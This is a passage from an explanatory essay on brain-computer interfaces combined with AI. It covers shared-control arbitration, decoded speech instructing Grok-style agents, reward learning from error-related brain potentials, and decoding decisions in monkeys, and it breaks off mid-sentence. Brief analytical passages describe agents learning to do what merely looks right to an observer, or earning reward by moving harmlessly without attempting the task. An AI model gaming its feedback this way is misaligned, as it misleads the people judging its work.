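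No pair ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures must have been deliveries of the wrong item. A pair had to make four choices, and at 59% accuracy all four would be right only 12% of the time. The jaw clench, which the system classified correctly 96% of the time in tests, probably kept many trials from failing, as it did in NOIR. The online system also waited for three matching EEG readings before it accepted a choice, which may have helped.

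Douglas's study offers only weak evidence that people felt less in control under full automation. Ratings of positive agency (the sense of being the one who acts) differed across the three levels of autonomy overall, but the drop from shared autonomy to full automation was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Participants generally preferred full automation and found it less work. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users wanted more control even though a highly autonomous system performed better. Douglas's participants could all use their hands, and serving themselves simulated pasta had no consequences for their independence, so people who depend on a robot every day might choose differently.

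### When the AI is confident about the wrong goal

The cursor calculation assumed that the user wanted one of the two icons. Suppose he is heading for a third place that isn't on the AI's list, and his path implies a detour of 6 cm for A and 10 cm for B. Both goals explain his movements badly, with likelihoods of about 0.0025 and 0.00005. But the AI divides each likelihood by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives A a probability of 98%. The AI then takes 96% of the control and steers the cursor to A.

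Zurek and colleagues found this in a simulated robot arm. When they moved it along an efficient path to an unlisted goal, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. The simple arbitration rule would then have left the user with no control. Their method also checks how well the best goal explains the movements, as well as whether it explains them better than the other goals do. They estimate β for each goal from the user's path instead of fixing it in advance. β is high when the user has wasted little effort per step on the way to that goal. The AI's share of control is 1 − 1/β, using the likeliest goal's β, or 0 if that β is below 1. For example, β = 4 would give the AI 75% of the control, while a poor fit to every listed goal returns all of it to the user.

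They compared this with ordinary blending, which based the AI's share of control on the distance to the inferred goal. Eleven people operated the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the new method did about as well as ordinary blending. When it wasn't, or when people wanted to pour from a cup and the AI could only help with reaching for places, the new method reduced effort and errors because users didn't have to counteract the arm's movements. Users could then teach the AI to help with the new task by demonstrating it five times.

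This remedy is harder to apply to brain signals. Zurek and colleagues warn that when a user's input is very noisy, the system may mistake a listed goal for an unlisted one. EEG input is very noisy, so the system could withdraw its help because of the same poor signal that made the help necessary.

Blending can fail even when the AI has the right goal. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the average of two safe paths may be unsafe. If a vase stands in front of a cup, the user may steer left around it while the AI steers right, and blending their commands equally would send the hand into the vase.

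### Users who adapt to the assistance

People learn to use a BCI by seeing what their attempts produce. With assistance, they see the blended result, so they may not notice errors that the AI has corrected. A user might learn to give a rough command in the right direction and let the AI finish, or to exaggerate every command to counteract the AI's influence. Either habit could work well until the assistance changes or stops. Farhadi and colleagues call for systems in which user and machine adapt to each other continuously, but note that most current BCIs use fixed control policies. The studies by Downey's and Kao's groups covered only a few sessions per person and did not measure how months of assistance affect a person's unassisted control.

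Assistance may also interfere with recalibration. The method Wilson and colleagues used infers the intended target from the cursor's path, so if an AI has guided the cursor smoothly to the wrong target, the method could retrain the decoder on that mistake.

### Can the user overrule the AI?

Farhadi and colleagues argue that the human should lead, and warn that a system that often overrides its users without a clear reason frustrates them and loses their trust. Downey's group replies that their users stayed in charge because they could steer the hand away from an object the system had wrongly identified as the target, and had full control again outside the cone. The second participant did this successfully on video, and neither participant complained that the assistance interfered with what they were trying to do.

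That reply is convincing for the outer part of the cone, where the user's commands still have a substantial effect. When a is 0.86, as in the cursor example, the user's command would have to be about six times as strong as the AI's to cancel it. At Downey's grasping position, where a is 0.999, the user's command to leave has only a thousandth of its normal effect. The user can still prevent the grasp by refusing to close the hand, but can hardly move the hand elsewhere.

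Arbitration can instead give the user more control when the two commands conflict. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for people who correct a robot with a hand-held device, does this when the human's command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's policy is uncertain, or when the human pushes hard. In the cursor example, control would shift towards the user as soon as the decoder pointed at B. A hand-held device is accurate enough that a conflicting command usually means the person disagrees with the robot, but a conflicting command from a brain decoder may only mean that the signal is noisy. Shifting control to the user every time would then lose much of the benefit of assistance.

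Waiting can help distinguish random decoding errors from a real change of mind, because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps while a change of mind persists. But if the person has changed their mind, the AI keeps steering to the wrong place during the wait, and a decoder that has drifted may also produce persistent errors. A separate stop signal avoids this problem if the person can produce one reliably. The jaw clench in Douglas's study did not compete with the AI for control, though it worked only before the robot began to act.

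## Giving instructions to language models and AI agents through decoded speech

The interfaces described so far pass on a direction, a target or a choice from a short menu. With a sentence, a person can ask for something the designers didn't list in advance. Current AI systems already take instructions as text, so someone whose speech a BCI can decode could use them without any new kind of AI. But a language model helps decode the speech, so some of the words may come from the model. The AI contributes more if it also drafts whole replies, and more still if it acts on the person's computer.

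### From brain activity to a sentence

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, uses the best-documented speech system. David Brandman implanted its four arrays in Harrell's brain in 2023, and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) explains how the system works.

1. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer calculates two numbers for each of the 256 electrodes: a count of spikes and the power of the signal at the frequencies where spikes show up.
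2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recent numbers into probabilities for 41 options. These are the 39 phonemes of American English, silence, and a blank that means "nothing new yet".
3. A language model searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits the phonemes. It is an n-gram model, which estimates how probable each word is from the few words before it. Harrell sees the words on a screen as he tries to speak.
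4. When he stops, the system searches again over the whole sentence with a fuller n-gram model, and a large language model rescores the leading candidates. In the latest version, this last step typically takes 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language models.

The phoneme network is often unsure which of two similar sounds Harrell attempted, and the language models settle the matter by a standard rule of probability:

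P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

The first factor on the right measures how well the recorded brain activity fits the word. The second is the language-model prior, the probability that the language model assigns to the word without using any brain signal.

Suppose a man tries to say "turn off the van" to his wife. "Van" and "fan" differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate during the first sound. The brain signal fits "van" twice as well as "fan", but after "turn off the", the language model gives "fan" ten times the probability of "van". The odds in favour of "fan" are therefore 10 × ½, or 5 to 1, and the system prints "fan". It would print "van" only if the signal fit "van" more than ten times as well as "fan".

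The prior usually helps, because people mostly say probable things. It does the most harm to unusual names and odd requests, and it makes mistakes hard to spot because they come out as normal English. Harrell rated the decoded sentence "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, which nobody else could have known. He also counted "cat" for "cats" as an error. That difference hardly matters in conversation, but an AI agent would act differently on "delete the draft" and "delete the drafts".

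### Accuracy in tests and at home

According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Harrell's decoder got 99.6% of words right on the first day with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words and accuracy dropped to 90.2%, but with more training data it rose to 97.5%.

The table compares his later results with the figure that Neuralink announced in October 2026 for one participant in its speech trial, VOICE.

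| Speaker and task | Words per minute | Words wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell, copying sentences with his voice | 30.6 | Under 1% | Peer-reviewed |
| Harrell, copying sentences silently | 49.7 | 3.5% | Peer-reviewed |
| Harrell, his own sentences at home | 56 | Not measurable | Peer-reviewed, rated by Harrell |
| Neuralink participant, first week of use | 75 | 5.8% | Company post on X |

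"Silently" means that Harrell moved his face as if speaking but made no sound. He found that this took less effort and switched to it for everyday use. Before the implant, he communicated at only six or seven words a minute, either through an expert interpreter or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. He now sometimes uses the system for 12 hours straight, his researcher Nicholas Card told UC Davis Health (2026).

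At home there is no target sentence to compare with the output, so the researchers relied on Harrell's own ratings of 183,060 sentences. The system got 53.3% of them completely right at the first attempt. Harrell corrected another 12.9% on screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning that about two thirds or more of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. His sentences averaged 11 words, so if errors were spread evenly, getting 53% of sentences fully right would correspond to getting about 94% of words right. This rough estimate suggests that the decoder is less accurate in ordinary conversation than the headline figure of 99%. According to the paper, accuracy in conversation was not consistently as high as in the copying tests.

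Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute is harder to assess. *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that the company also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, and that it called the speed comparable to normal conversation without giving a direct comparison. That speed would be faster than Harrell's, with more errors than he made when copying silently. But the participants, implants and perhaps the tests differed, so these numbers aren't enough to tell which system is better.

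With an error rate of 5.8% per word, a 12-word instruction has slightly less than a 50% chance of being decoded without a mistake, if errors occur independently.

### Drafting replies with Grok

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, also has ALS and can't speak. He types by moving a cursor with his implant. In April 2025, he invited questions on X. One of his replies said he was "typing this straight from my brain", but another user noticed its fluent phrasing and punctuation, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*. Smith had asked the chatbot Grok to turn his text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

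Smith also uses AI suggestions in private conversations. A friend once asked him for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked the AI's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and the friend heard it in Smith's own voice, which software had cloned from old recordings. Smith readily said that the joke wasn't his idea.

Smith's claim of responsibility is reasonable for any message he read and approved, just as a politician is responsible for a speech that an aide wrote, although legal authorship may be a separate question. But his approval means less if writing his own reply would take several minutes and accepting a draft takes seconds, because he then has a reason to accept a draft that is only roughly what he meant. The neurologist Eran Klein, whom Tangermann quotes, describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

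Tangermann also asks whether Musk, who controls Neuralink, xAI and X, could be influencing Smith's answers, but gives no evidence that this has happened. If a company did slant its drafts slightly, the user would have trouble noticing, because each draft would still be acceptable on its own.

### Handing the task to an agent

Smith could read a reply before he posted it, but the "Hey Neuralink" prototype sends the user's words to an agent that acts on them. According to Tesla Mag's summary of a Neuralink post of 29 October 2026, engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant and built prototypes of eight functions with him, including the Grok agent. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* adds that Grok takes control of the computer's operating system to do the task. Its mistakes could therefore do more damage than a badly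 worded reply.

Neuralink presented the agent as an early illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow, and warned that one participant's experience does not predict anyone else's. Its post gives no speed or accuracy figures, and the 75 words a minute can't fill this gap, because that figure came from a separate announcement a day earlier and measured only speech decoding. A proper evaluation would have to report at least:

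- how often the system misses the wake phrase, and how often it detects the phrase by mistake
- how often the decoded instruction differs from the intended one
- what share of tasks the agent completes correctly, and how often the person has to step in
- how long a task takes compared with the same person doing it with a decoded cursor

The nearest precedent with published measurements is a much simpler system. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, a man with ALS operated computer applications with six spoken commands, which a decoder identified from signals recorded by ECoG electrodes on the surface of his brain. He could give a command at any time, and the median accuracy was 90.59% over three months without recalibration. Each command had a fixed meaning, so no agent had to work out what he wanted.

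### An instruction in words

The participant gives Grok an instruction in words, not a policy, and the instruction leaves many choices open. "Order my usual coffee" doesn't specify which shop to use if the usual one is closed, whether to accept a substitute or how much to tip. The agent makes those choices, and the person may learn of them only afterwards.

The agent that receives the decoded sentence will also tend to favour what people usually mean. Even if the decoder gets "turn off the van" right, an agent that controls the house might take "van" for a decoding error and switch off the fan. Either system can therefore replace an unusual request with a more common one.

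Harrell instead uses decoded speech as his keyboard and decoded hand movements as his mouse, so he chooses each click himself. He used the cursor for about two hours a day on average and kept a full-time job. An agent could save him much of that effort, but he would have to supervise it.

The simplest form of supervision is for the person to confirm the instruction before the agent starts. Harrell's interface already shows him the decoded text and lets him correct it with his eyes or the cursor before he has it read aloud or typed into his computer. The same interface could wait for his approval before sending an instruction to an agent. That would let him catch decoding errors but not bad choices the agent makes later, so the agent would also have to ask before any step that is hard to undo, such as paying or sending a message. It shouldn't ask before every click, because that could take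 the person as much effort as doing the task with a cursor.

The person also needs a way to interrupt the system. Harrell's decoder shows words within about a quarter of a second, but it typically needs another 1.2 seconds after he finishes to finalise even a fairly short sentence. The system could respond faster to a spoken "stop" by acting on the provisional word, but it would also make more false stops. If a stop command worked 90.59% of the time, like the commands in the ECoG study, it would fail about once in every eleven attempts. Harrell can also press an on-screen button by looking at it for half a second to a second. The best emergency stop may bypass the brain decoder, as this button and the jaw clench in NOIR do.

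Tesla Mag's account of the Neuralink prototype mentions a faster way to correct decoded text, but it doesn't mention a step where the participant approves the agent's plan or a control for stopping the agent.

### When inner speech sets off a command

All of this assumes that the person meant to give a command. That is usually a safe assumption with attempted speech, which takes deliberate effort. It is less safe with inner speech, the voice in which people talk to themselves. According to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, the motor cortex is also active during inner speech, though less strongly. The same implants can therefore pick it up.

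Some users would welcome decoders that work from imagined speech, since imagining a word takes less effort than trying to say it. Neuralink appears to be moving in this direction. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how the company calibrated the decoder of Kenneth Shock, the second VOICE participant. He first said sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally imagined them without moving. Participants can now also see their signal strength in real time, which El Español notes helps them learn which imagined actions give the decoder the most useful data.

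Until recently, inner-speech decoders could handle only a few words. *Brain reading device is best yet at decoding internal speech* describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that decoded a few imagined words from two people. Kunz and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Cell* decoding imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Their four participants, three with ALS and one who had had a brainstem stroke, already had implants in the motor cortex. At best, the decoder got 74% of the words right. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist who did not take part, called the work "a fantastic advance" in The New York Times (2025).

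Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could detect inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When participants counted shapes on a screen, the decoder detected some of the number words they were presumably saying to themselves. Because an agent can start acting on a single short command, even this limited decoding could trigger an action the person did not intend, though it is far from reading private thoughts at will.

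Stanford Medicine (2025) interviewed Frank Willett, one of the researchers, about the study and its implications. The team tested two safeguards:

- For decoders of attempted speech, they added examples of inner speech to the training data and labelled them as silence. The decoder learned to produce no words when the person was only imagining speech.
- For decoders of inner speech, they used a password. The system printed nothing until the user imagined an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

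"Hey Neuralink" resembles the password, but it is a worse choice because people who own the device will think of the phrase whenever they remember using the feature or wonder whether to use it. Hardly anyone thinks "chitty chitty bang bang" by accident. VOICE participants also used to press a button to start and stop the decoding, but Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026) reports that the new software detects attempts to speak automatically. This helps people who can hardly move, but pressing the button reliably showed that they wanted their speech decoded.

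For an agent that is always ready, the rate of false activations matters more than how often the system recognises the wake phrase. Suppose a detector mistakes one in 10,000 other imagined phrases for the wake phrase. If a person imagines 5,000 such phrases a day, the agent will activate by mistake once every two days on average. Some of these activations will have no effect, because no sensible task follows.

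Harrell's system has a privacy mode that prevents the computer from saving his brain signals and sentences, but the decoder keeps working as usual.

A password also only controls when decoding starts. A user might deliberately wake the agent, think "tell my brother I'll come on Sunday", and then add to himself "if I really have to". If the decoder picks up both parts, the brother may receive both. Training the decoder to ignore inner speech would help only if the user gives commands by attempting to speak. A user who only imagines saying his commands would have to read the message before the agent sends it.

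## Training an AI agent on the brain's reactions to its actions

A decoded instruction affects one task, but training an agent on the reactions of a person watching it can have a more lasting effect. When someone notices an error, their own or a machine's, their brain produces a brief electrical response called an error-related potential (ErrP). *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes it as a dip in the EEG signal 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error, followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response is automatic, so the person doesn't have to press or say anything.

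### From a reaction to a reward

The training works as follows:

1. The agent acts while a person wearing an EEG cap watches.
2. A decoder takes roughly the next second of EEG and outputs p, the probability that it contains an ErrP.
3. The training program converts p into a score, r_brain, and adds it to the reward from the task itself.

r = r_task + a r_brain

Here a is the weight of the brain's score, whereas in shared control it was the AI's share of control. A simple choice of score is r_brain = 0.5 − p. If a is 0.3, the action lowers the agent's reward by 0.09 when p is 0.8 and raises it by 0.09 when p is 0.2.

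The extra term helps most when the task reward is rare. A robot arm that is rewarded only for putting a can in the right place may make thousands of attempts without earning a reward, but an observer can react to every movement.

Here, the observer's brain signals are used only to evaluate the agent's actions. The observer doesn't choose what the agent does next, and changes its policy only through the reward. This is close to what niplav calls input of values, except that the observer reacts to actions as they happen instead of rating possible outcomes in advance.

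### Early experiments with games and robots

In 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used ErrPs to train a simulated robot arm to pick the middle one of five objects. Poole and Lee review this and similar experiments, most of them proofs of concept with very simple tasks. By 2020 researchers had moved on to somewhat harder tasks. Akinola and colleagues trained a simulated robot to navigate, and found that brain feedback generally helped if the decoder was right more than 65% of the time, but had mixed results below that.

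In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) trained agents on three small games, including a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. Their main results come from five observers, who saw the agent move every 1.5 seconds. The simplest training method needed a reaction to every move, about 2,000 per run. Collecting that many would take 50 minutes, but the sessions lasted less than 15, so this method must have reused recorded reactions.

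Xu and colleagues' main method needed 76% fewer reactions. Before training began, people watched up to 20 games in the maze the agent would train on, and a model learned from their reactions to estimate how an observer would judge any move, including moves nobody had watched. The agent then trained on these estimates and learned 2.25 times faster than without them. The researchers also reduced the weight of the estimates during training, from 3 at the start to about 0.25 after 200 games, which limited the harm from wrong reactions.

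To calibrate an ErrP decoder, researchers need to know which moves are errors, but if they already knew this for the maze, they would have little need for an observer. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated the decoder on a simpler game, in which the player catches a falling egg, and then used it on the maze. There, it scored a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct move about 81% of the time.

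### Robot arms and recorded reactions

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal area. The task reward depended only on success and collisions. The EEG came from an older public dataset of 12 people watching a robot, so nobody watched the simulated arm.

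| Weight of the brain's score | Mean success rate | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain feedback) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so a spread of 0.45 around a mean of 0.37 is close to the largest possible. The arm must have succeeded almost always in some evaluations and almost never in others. With spreads this wide, the differences between neighbouring weights mean little. There is better evidence at a weight of 0.3, where the arm learned faster than without feedback for nearly all of the 12 people's decoders, with five training runs per decoder.

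At a weight of 0.5, the arm succeeded least often but also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noisy brain signal made the arm too cautious. The formula may also have contributed, because r_brain is positive whenever the decoder finds no error, so an arm can earn reward by moving harmlessly and never lifting anything.

In a December 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim used the same recordings for a similar simulated task. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain feedback and in none with the task reward alone. With a hand-designed reward that scored the arm's path, it succeeded in 54%. The highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best returns, although 0.5 had been the worst weight for success in the November study. The weight evidently has to be tuned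 for each task.

It is also unclear how the brain signals were matched to the arm's actions. The 12 people had reacted to a different robot, so their recordings don't show what they thought of the simulated arm's actions. The training program could have picked a recorded error reaction each time the arm did something wrong, but then the program's own rule would have determined what counted as wrong. Kim and colleagues describe no such rule. If the program played the recordings in order, the reactions were unrelated to the arm's actions, and any benefit must have come from something else.

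The thesis mentions feeding "time-aligned" segments to the decoder, but this doesn't settle the matter. It also attributes the arm's longer paths to people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but the people had never seen these obstacles. Repeating the training with shuffled recordings, much like Li's substitution test, would show whether the brain signal caused the improvement.

### Reactions in blood flow

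Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University tried fNIRS, which measures blood flow, in place of EEG. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), they recorded the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. When participants only watched, the agent performed well at first and then badly by design.

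The researchers trained decoders on these recordings but did not train an agent. They measured the decoders by F1, which combines the share of real cases a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The average F1 was 0.67 for telling good behaviour from bad (guessing gives 0.50) and 0.46 for telling apart three levels of behaviour (guessing gives 0.33). Scores fell to around or below chance on people whose data was not used in training. The decoders used overlapping windows of a few seconds, so even the scores for people in the training data may be too high if overlapping windows were split between the training and test data.

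*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, July 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up and place a cube. The feedback again came from recordings, but each one came with the robot action that the person was watching or controlling at the time, so the link between feedback and action is much clearer than in Kim's studies.

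Adding the brain's score to the reward, as in the formula above, made little or no difference, but adding it to the agent's Q-values worked clearly better. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action in a given situation. The policy uses these estimates to choose actions, so changing them affects behaviour more directly than changing the reward. The gain shrank when the researchers randomly corrupted the decoder's output, which is good evidence that the output was responsible for it. The recordings improved learning only early in training, until the arm succeeded about 20% of the time.

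Both Tufts studies labelled an action as good or bad by comparing it with what near-optimal policies would do, and assumed that the observer agreed. If an observer missed a mistake or preferred a different approach, the label would not have matched their judgement. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) avoids this assumption by using button presses to label the EEG. Participants watched an agent in a maze and pressed the button whenever they thought it had moved against the cue.

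### Replacing the observer with a model

An ErrP comes only after the error, and someone must wear an EEG cap throughout training to provide ErrPs. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains a simulated driver without anyone wearing a cap during that training. A network first learns to predict people's brain responses from images of driving scenes, and its predictions then form part of the driver's reward.

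The agent can then train for as long as necessary without an observer, and the same predictor can serve many agents. But the person can no longer react to anything new the agent does. If the predictor is wrong about an unusual scene, the agent will learn from the wrong feedback every time that scene comes up. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using brain data much more broadly, by training general-purpose models on large sets of brain recordings.

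### False alarms from a good agent

Suppose a decoder is right 75% of the time, both when the agent errs and when it acts correctly. This is slightly better than the averages of 73% and 70% that Xu and colleagues report for the maze. If an observer watches 1,000 steps of an agent that errs on 10% of them, the decoder flags 75 of the 100 errors but also 225 of the 900 correct steps, so only 25% of its 300 alarms are right.

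| Steps on which the agent errs | Alarms per 1,000 steps | Alarms that are right | Information per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 10% | 300 | 25% | 0.07 bits |
| 1% | 255 | 3% | 0.008 bits |

The signal therefore becomes less informative as the agent improves, even though the decoder's accuracy stays the same. The last column shows how much each decoded reaction reveals about whether the step was wrong. A perfect observer would also provide less information as errors became rarer, but at an error rate of 1% it would still provide 0.08 bits per step, ten times as much as this decoder.

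The decoder's errors matter less in training than in an emergency stop, because training averages over many steps. As an emergency stop for an agent that errs on 10% of steps, the decoder would halt the agent unnecessarily three times for every error it caught. In training, if the agent makes the same mistake nine times, the majority of the nine decoded reactions will be right 95% of the time, provided the decoder's errors are independent. This probably explains why some agents have learned from decoders that were less than 60% accurate, as Poole and Lee report. But a good agent rarely repeats any one mistake, so collecting nine reactions to it could take a very long time.

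The scoring formula must also account for how often the agent errs. A decoder calibrated on data in which half the steps are errors will output p = 0.75 when it flags an error. If the agent errs on only 10% of steps, the correct value is 0.25, and r_brain should be +0.25 instead of −0.25. Without this correction, the agent is penalized for many actions that were probably fine.

Poole and Lee cite evidence that frequent errors alter the average shape of the ErrP, so a decoder calibrated on an agent that makes many mistakes may not work well for one that makes few.

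### What brain feedback adds to a button press

A person can also tell an agent that it has made a mistake by pressing a button, which requires no EEG cap or decoder. Xu and colleagues argue that error-related potentials (ErrPs) are more accurate, faster and more comfortable than button presses. They asked online workers to label each move of a maze agent as right or wrong by pressing a key, and excluded trials in which people responded to fewer than half the moves.

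With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones. The EEG decoder averaged 70% and 73%, so it was better only at catching errors. With half a second between moves, the workers caught 22% of the errors. But the EEG observers were never tested at that pace, and people wearing electrodes in a laboratory probably pay more attention than anonymous online workers. A fair test would have the same people label moves by hand and have their EEG decoded.

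The evidence that brain signals give faster feedback is weaker still. The brain reacts before the finger moves, but the decoder needed 800 milliseconds of EEG after each move, and the workers took only 539 milliseconds on average to mark a wrong one. With fNIRS the delay is 5 to 7 seconds. Poole and Lee also describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people compared pairs of behaviours, and agents trained on ErrPs did slightly worse than agents trained on people's explicit choices.

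Brain feedback saves people the effort of responding, which matters most to those who can't press a button. It could also help someone whose hands are busy. For example, a person demonstrating a task to a robot could evaluate their own movements at the same time, so that the robot doesn't copy the ones they regret. But the observer still has to pay attention, and some participants in the first Tufts study called watching the video games "boring".

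Some researchers have also tried to decode how serious an error was, or to use another brain response, the P300, as a sign of approval. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) estimates from EEG how satisfied people are with a generated image and uses this to guide further generation, without retraining the model. A slider could also convey degrees of approval, probably more accurately. Even when half the steps are errors, the 75% decoder supplies only 0.19 bits per step. At one move every 1.5 seconds, that is 0.13 bits per second, compared with 6.5 bits per second for the monkey implant that Santhanam's group used to select targets.

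An ErrP also doesn't show why the observer reacted. If an observer reacts as a robot arm passes a glass, the arm may have come too close, moved too fast or gone for the wrong object, or the observer may have reacted to something else in the room. The training program can link the ErrP only to the action just before it, so it has to infer the cause from many repetitions. An observer who can speak could give the reason directly, for example by telling the robot to keep away from the glass.

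Errors that the observer doesn't notice are a more serious problem. Most of these systems treat the absence of an ErrP as approval, so a mistake that looks fine earns the same reward as a good action. A better but unfamiliar move can also surprise the observer and look like an error. In both cases, the agent learns to do what looks right to the observer, which is reliable only in tasks that the observer can judge at a glance.

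## Supplying human judgement and planning to an AI system

With input of cognition, a person does some of the thinking before an agent acts, whereas an observer whose brain signals serve as a reward can only react to what the agent has already done. In niplav's main example, a connected human takes over long-term planning from the AI, because an AI that plans only a few steps ahead is less likely to pursue a distant goal that nobody gave it.

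Such a system has two levels. A planner chooses the next subgoal, g, and an executor chooses each action with the policy π(a | o, g). The person takes over the planner's job. If the system manages a school's renovation, she might decide to renovate the roof before the classrooms and to stop all drilling during exams. The AI would then collect quotes, book deliveries and answer the builders' emails.

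Most current AI agents rely on one large network for everything, so engineers can't simply replace a planning part with a person. The executor also has to plan a little, since getting three quotes by Friday takes several steps, so someone must decide where its short-range planning ends. niplav's other example, modelling people, is also hard to separate. A language model trained on human writing has already learned a lot about how people behave, and that knowledge stays in the model even if the system consults a person instead.

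The person can supply the plan through a BCI only if the recorded brain activity contains it in a form that a decoder can read, and the decoder's output reaches the executor in time and in a form it can act on. Transmission speed is the smallest of these problems. At the 56 words a minute that Casey Harrell reached at home with his speech implant, a 200-word plan takes less than four minutes to dictate, while working it out may take days. Reading a plan directly from the brain is therefore worthwhile only if it captures something the person can't easily put into words.

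### Reading a decision while it forms

Some of the most detailed readings of a decision in progress come from monkeys choosing between two options. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) recorded from 192 electrodes in the premotor and primary motor cortex of two monkeys as they judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right and reached for the matching target.

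Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder converted the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of spikes into a number called the decision variable, DV. Its sign gives the predicted choice and its size gives the probability that the prediction is right:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−|DV|))

A decision variable (DV) of 0 means the decoder assigns both choices equal probability. A DV of 1 means it assigns one choice a probability of 73%, and a DV of 3 means 95%. The decoder began to predict the monkeys' choices about 250 milliseconds after the dots appeared. For the longest displays, its accuracy reached 99% in one monkey and 98% in the other.

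Peixoto and colleagues then used the decoder to control the experiment. When the DV reached a set value, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to answer at once. The monkeys' choices matched the probabilities from the formula to within 2% on average. The DV also contained information that the dots did not. A statistical model predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's from the motion of the dots alone, and adding each trial's DV raised its accuracy by more than 10%.

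In another experiment, the computer removed the dots after the DV changed sign, which suggested that the monkey had changed its mind. This happened 985 times in one monkey and 1,727 times in the other. The monkeys could not confirm that they had changed their minds, but as in earlier behavioural experiments, these events were rarer when the motion was strong, usually came early in the trial, and corrected more errors than they introduced. The researchers had not trained the decoder to find changes of mind, so this agreement is good evidence that it was tracking the decision.

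Unlike the dots task, many human decisions have no correct answer. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes two monkeys that sometimes had a free choice of target. A decoder trained on trials with only one viable target also worked reliably on the free choices. Most of these choices were quick and unwavering, but in some the monkey seemed to change its mind, and in others it took a while to form a clear plan of movement.

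An AI system could use such a signal to time its actions. If it were waiting for a person to choose between two roofers, it could hold off while the DV was small and hire one once the DV had stayed large for a while. But the monkeys reported every decision with an arm movement, and the electrodes were in areas that prepare arm movements. A person comparing two roofers isn't preparing to reach for either, so electrodes in the same areas might pick up little of her deliberation.

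### Weighting votes by confidence

EEG can't follow a decision in this detail, but it can give some indication of whether an answer is correct. Researchers have used this in collaborative BCIs, which combine brain signals from several people. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* lists three ways to combine them: averaging the raw signals, pooling the features extracted from them, or decoding each person's signals separately and combining the results by vote. Voting often works best, probably because brain signals differ so much between people.

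Early systems decoded each person's choice from EEG. *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) reports that groups using these systems beat individuals who pressed a key, but did much worse than equally large groups voting by key press. The decoders misread too many votes. A laboratory at the University of Essex therefore let people vote by hand and used EEG only to estimate how likely each vote was to be right. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* describes an early version, in which ten people compared sets of shapes that appeared very briefly.

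Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, made the task more realistic. Participants saw a picture of penguins for a quarter of a second and clicked to say whether it also contained a polar bear. From two features of the EEG and the response time, the system computed a weight w between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the person had answered correctly. The researchers fitted this estimate separately for each person, using trials where they knew whether the answer was right. The group's answer was then

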